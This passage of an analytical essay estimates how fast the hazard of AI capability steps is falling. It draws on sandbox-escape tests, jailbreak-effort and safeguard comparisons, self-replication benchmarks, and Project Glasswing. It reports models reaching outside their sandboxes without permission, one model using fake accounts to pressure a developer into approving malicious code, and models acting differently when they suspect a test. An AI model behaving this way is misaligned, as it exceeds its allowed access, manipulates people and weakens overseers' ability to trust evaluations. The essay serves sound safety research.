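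### Escapes from weakened sandboxes

The steepest recent fall comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models in more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used material from outside the sandbox 39 percent of the time. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so 3.1 percent of the time. If hazard had fallen as fast as this rate, g would be about 600 percent a year, six times the fastest case in the timing examples.

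A second test, Siren, examines the models' behavior more closely. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving an agent a routine task that something outside its sandbox would help it finish. According to Faisal, this might be a password or a file, and the agent never receives permission to leave. Every model faces the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios, which cover 26 kinds of sandbox. In 25.8 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The figure was 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, released in September, and between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found.

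Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so this comparison is between two different capability steps. Better behavior from a stronger model is encouraging, but a stronger model can also do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can take more serious actions afterward. Use of outside material fell by a factor of about 12.6. The hazard from escapes also fell only if the combined increase in the model's ability to find a way out and the severity of its actions afterward was smaller than that.

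Siren also allows a comparison within a single model, which holds capability fixed, as a measurement of g requires. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Mythos 5's rate of misuse fell from 25.8 percent to 0.1 percent when Anthropic combined three protective measures: telling the agent what kind of sandbox it was in and what the rules were, giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses, and using a separate check on each action before it ran. But the result doesn't show how much safety methods improved between two dates, because much of the reduction needed no new discovery; anyone could have written clear rules in June, for example. Anthropic also used Siren to tune the check on actions, so the check may work less well elsewhere.

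Another reason not to infer a rate of decline from these series is that Mythos 5 was an unusually bad starting point. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both the institute and Anthropic found it the most aggressive model they tested. A series that starts with the worst model will show a fall even if the average model hasn't improved.

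The decline also doesn't closely follow release dates. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both date from September, yet one misused outside material in 12.7 percent of scenarios and the other in at most 1.6 percent. The difference presumably comes from how Anthropic trained them. 杨 writes that the company has not fully established why its newer models do better, though it thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped. Newer models also more often treat a situation as a test and act on that belief, which makes any good result weaker evidence of how they behave outside tests. Mythos 5.2 did this in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

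In September 2026, however, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents. The change could mean that hazard had risen, or that the company had underestimated it before. Anthropic kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but describes such ratings as "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment call. A scale with so few levels also can't show how fast hazard is falling.

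Even if the hazard per capability step has fallen reliably in the past, it might not keep falling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, but it also acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Safeguards against misuse

The evidence on deliberate misuse is similar, with impressive progress in the best cases and little in others. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. Expert testers tried to jailbreak each one, which means getting it to answer requests its developers had tried to block, in this case requests related to biological weapons. The testers broke the first system in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but the second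 took them more than seven hours and they had to invent a new attack.

The fall in hazard from a fortyfold increase in jailbreaking effort depends on who wants to attack, so it may not be fortyfold. If a tenth of the people who would spend ten minutes on a jailbreak also have the skill and patience to spend seven hours, hazard falls by a factor of ten. In every system they have examined, the testers have also found a jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request.

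The same institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, with capability accounting for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. The amount of work the developer had put into defenses mattered most. So safeguards don't improve with time or with stronger models unless developers work on them.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports a test of the safeguards on four leading models under identical conditions. Breaking the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, whereas those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. An attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to break, so if all four were equally useful to an attacker, further improving the safeguards of the best two would not reduce the hazard.

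Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make this problem worse because users can cheaply remove the safeguards. The AI Security Institute estimates that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Going by the midpoints, society now has about a third less time to prepare before a new hacking ability is available without safeguards. The *Trends Report* adds that a given capability gets cheaper to develop every year, so more developers would have to protect it. The misuse hazard of a given capability could therefore rise over time even as the best safeguards improve.

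Safeguards seem to be interfering less with ordinary use. Fable is the version of Mythos with strict safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in September those safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on a test of computer tasks unrelated to hacking. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that two months later, in early tests of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocked requests, and that Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. This doesn't directly reduce the hazard of a capability step, but developers are more likely to keep a safeguard that annoys fewer customers.

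### Safer steps and rising total hazard

Few safety measures have a known effect on a specific model. One that does is the Chinese company Moonshot's removal of material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still above its predecessor's 33 percent.

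If hacking ability is a fair guide to hazard, removing the data made this step less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. But it canceled only about a sixth of the increase, so the new model is still much better at hacking than the old one. Moonshot later published the weights, which makes data removal more valuable than most safeguards because users can't simply switch it off. The UK institute had seen early evidence that the method can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but was unsure how precise or effective it would be in practice.

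Other measures of dangerous ability have risen too. The *Trends Report* gives success rates on simplified tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself across the internet. The rates rose from under 5 percent for the best model of early 2023 to over 60 percent for two models by summer 2025. The institute had not seen any model spontaneously try to copy itself, and thought that current ones were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

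Whether total hazard rises depends on how quickly companies move on to the next step. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If each doubling counts as one step, companies take about 3.3 steps a year. The UK institute had estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months for hacking tasks up to mid-2025, or 1.5 steps a year. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is only suggestive evidence that the pace has increased. But if steps did speed up that much, the hazard of each one would have to fall by 55 percent to keep the yearly total from rising.

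Later steps may also be more dangerous than earlier ones. Suppose the next doubling carries a hazard of 0.01, and at any given date each doubling is 50 percent more hazardous than the one before. Suppose also that safety research is so successful that the hazard of any given step falls at 100 percent a year.

| Years from now | Hazard of today's step, if taken then | Hazard of the step companies take then | Hazard per year at that pace |
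|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.020 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.029 | 0.096 |

After three years, today's step would be a twentieth as dangerous, but the world would face almost three times as much hazard a year. The starting hazard and the 50 percent increase per doubling are invented, and the size of the increase makes a large difference. To keep the yearly total from rising, the hazard of a given step has to fall by 27 percent a year if each doubling is 10 percent more hazardous than the last, and by 90 percent a year if each is twice as hazardous.

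So people who see AI becoming more dangerous every year and people who see safety methods improving every year may both be right. The problem is that companies take the steps too quickly to benefit from safety research, but someone who looks only at the last column of the table might conclude that the research isn't working.

### Project Glasswing

Companies have rarely held back a finished model so that others could prepare for it. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a striking leap in scores on many tests. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since GPT-2 to be initially withheld from the public. OpenAI had not known what to expect from GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. The worry about Mythos Preview was specific, as Mowshowitz expected a public release to give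 attackers previously unknown ways into essentially all the world's software.

Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model would answer requests on some sensitive topics, and that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

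Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12 because of a US export-control directive. Fable 5 returned in July, according to paddo.

The argument for waiting recommends this kind of deferral because each flaw that defenders fix makes the same model less dangerous to release. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that the model family helped uncover 271 security flaws in the Firefox browser, some of them up to 20 years old. This count covers only one program, and finding a flaw protects nobody until developers fix it and users install the update. The benefit also depends on how many flaws remain. If attackers could find 300 flaws, fixing 271 would remove about 90 percent of them, but if they could find 30,000, it would remove less than 1 percent.

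Mozilla's experience suggests that whether the hazard is falling depends on which model is used to search for bugs. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer who used successive Claude models to secure Firefox, said that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". But Pogorelec also quotes him as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Repairs made Firefox safer against the older models, and then a better model found flaws that they had missed.

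Anthropic's later decisions suggest that nine weeks of repairs did not make unrestricted access safe. The public version had safeguards from the start, and organizations still had to apply for most uses of the less restricted version in November. The general release in June therefore depended at least partly on blocking dangerous requests, and it is hard to tell how much the repairs contributed.

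The case is also weak support for waiting before building a model. Anthropic had already trained Mythos Preview, and so had already taken on the hazard of building it. Defenders found the flaws by using the model itself, so this fall in hazard depended on building the model. The case does support a delay between building a model and releasing it, with defenders getting access first. Such a delay can't last long if open-weight models catch up within four to seven months.

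### What would count as a measured rate

Researchers could now extend Mozilla's work with Claude by running Mythos Preview on the April 2026 version of Firefox and on the current one, with the same computing budget, and counting the working attacks it finds in each. The model is the same both times, so any change comes from the defenses. Repeating this for a representative set of programs would give a rate of decline for one kind of hazard.

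A similar test is possible for alignment. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of data and then train it further to behave as they want. A company could save a copy after the first stage, finish the training once with this year's safety methods and once with next year's, and compare the two finished models, which would have to be about equally capable. Outsiders would need to write the test scenarios and keep them secret, since a company that trains against a test will improve on it faster than it improves in general. For misuse, testers could put the same old model behind old and new safeguards and record how hard each is to break.

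If the hazard of a step is k₁ at one date and k₂ at a date T years later, then

g = ln(k₁/k₂)/T.

Misbehavior in a test can stand in for k only if it is proportional to the hazard. The first Mozilla-style test gives some evidence about defenses, and the alignment test gives some about behavior, but neither measures the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Estimating that chance will probably remain a matter of judgment. The AI Futures Project wants outside assessors to estimate each company's risk. They could make the judgment more useful if, besides rating the next step, they estimated every year how dangerous last year's step would be with current methods.

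Two dates would not be enough, because a single large improvement, like a new set of rules for agents, can look like a rapid yearly trend. The estimate could also be imprecise. Suppose a secret test has 1,000 scenarios, and the same starting model misbehaves in 8 percent of them with one set of methods and in 5 percent with methods developed six months later. The estimate of g is 94 percent a year, but allowing only for chance variation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 162 percent. In the earlier example of a single lasting step, the best delay is about seven years if g is 26 percent and just over two years if it is 162 percent. Longer intervals and more scenarios would narrow the range.

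A measured g would also include any progress that depends on stronger models, and a pause would stop that progress. To find out how much it contributes to the decline, researchers could limit a well-funded safety team to models from before a certain date and compare its yearly progress with that of teams using newer models.
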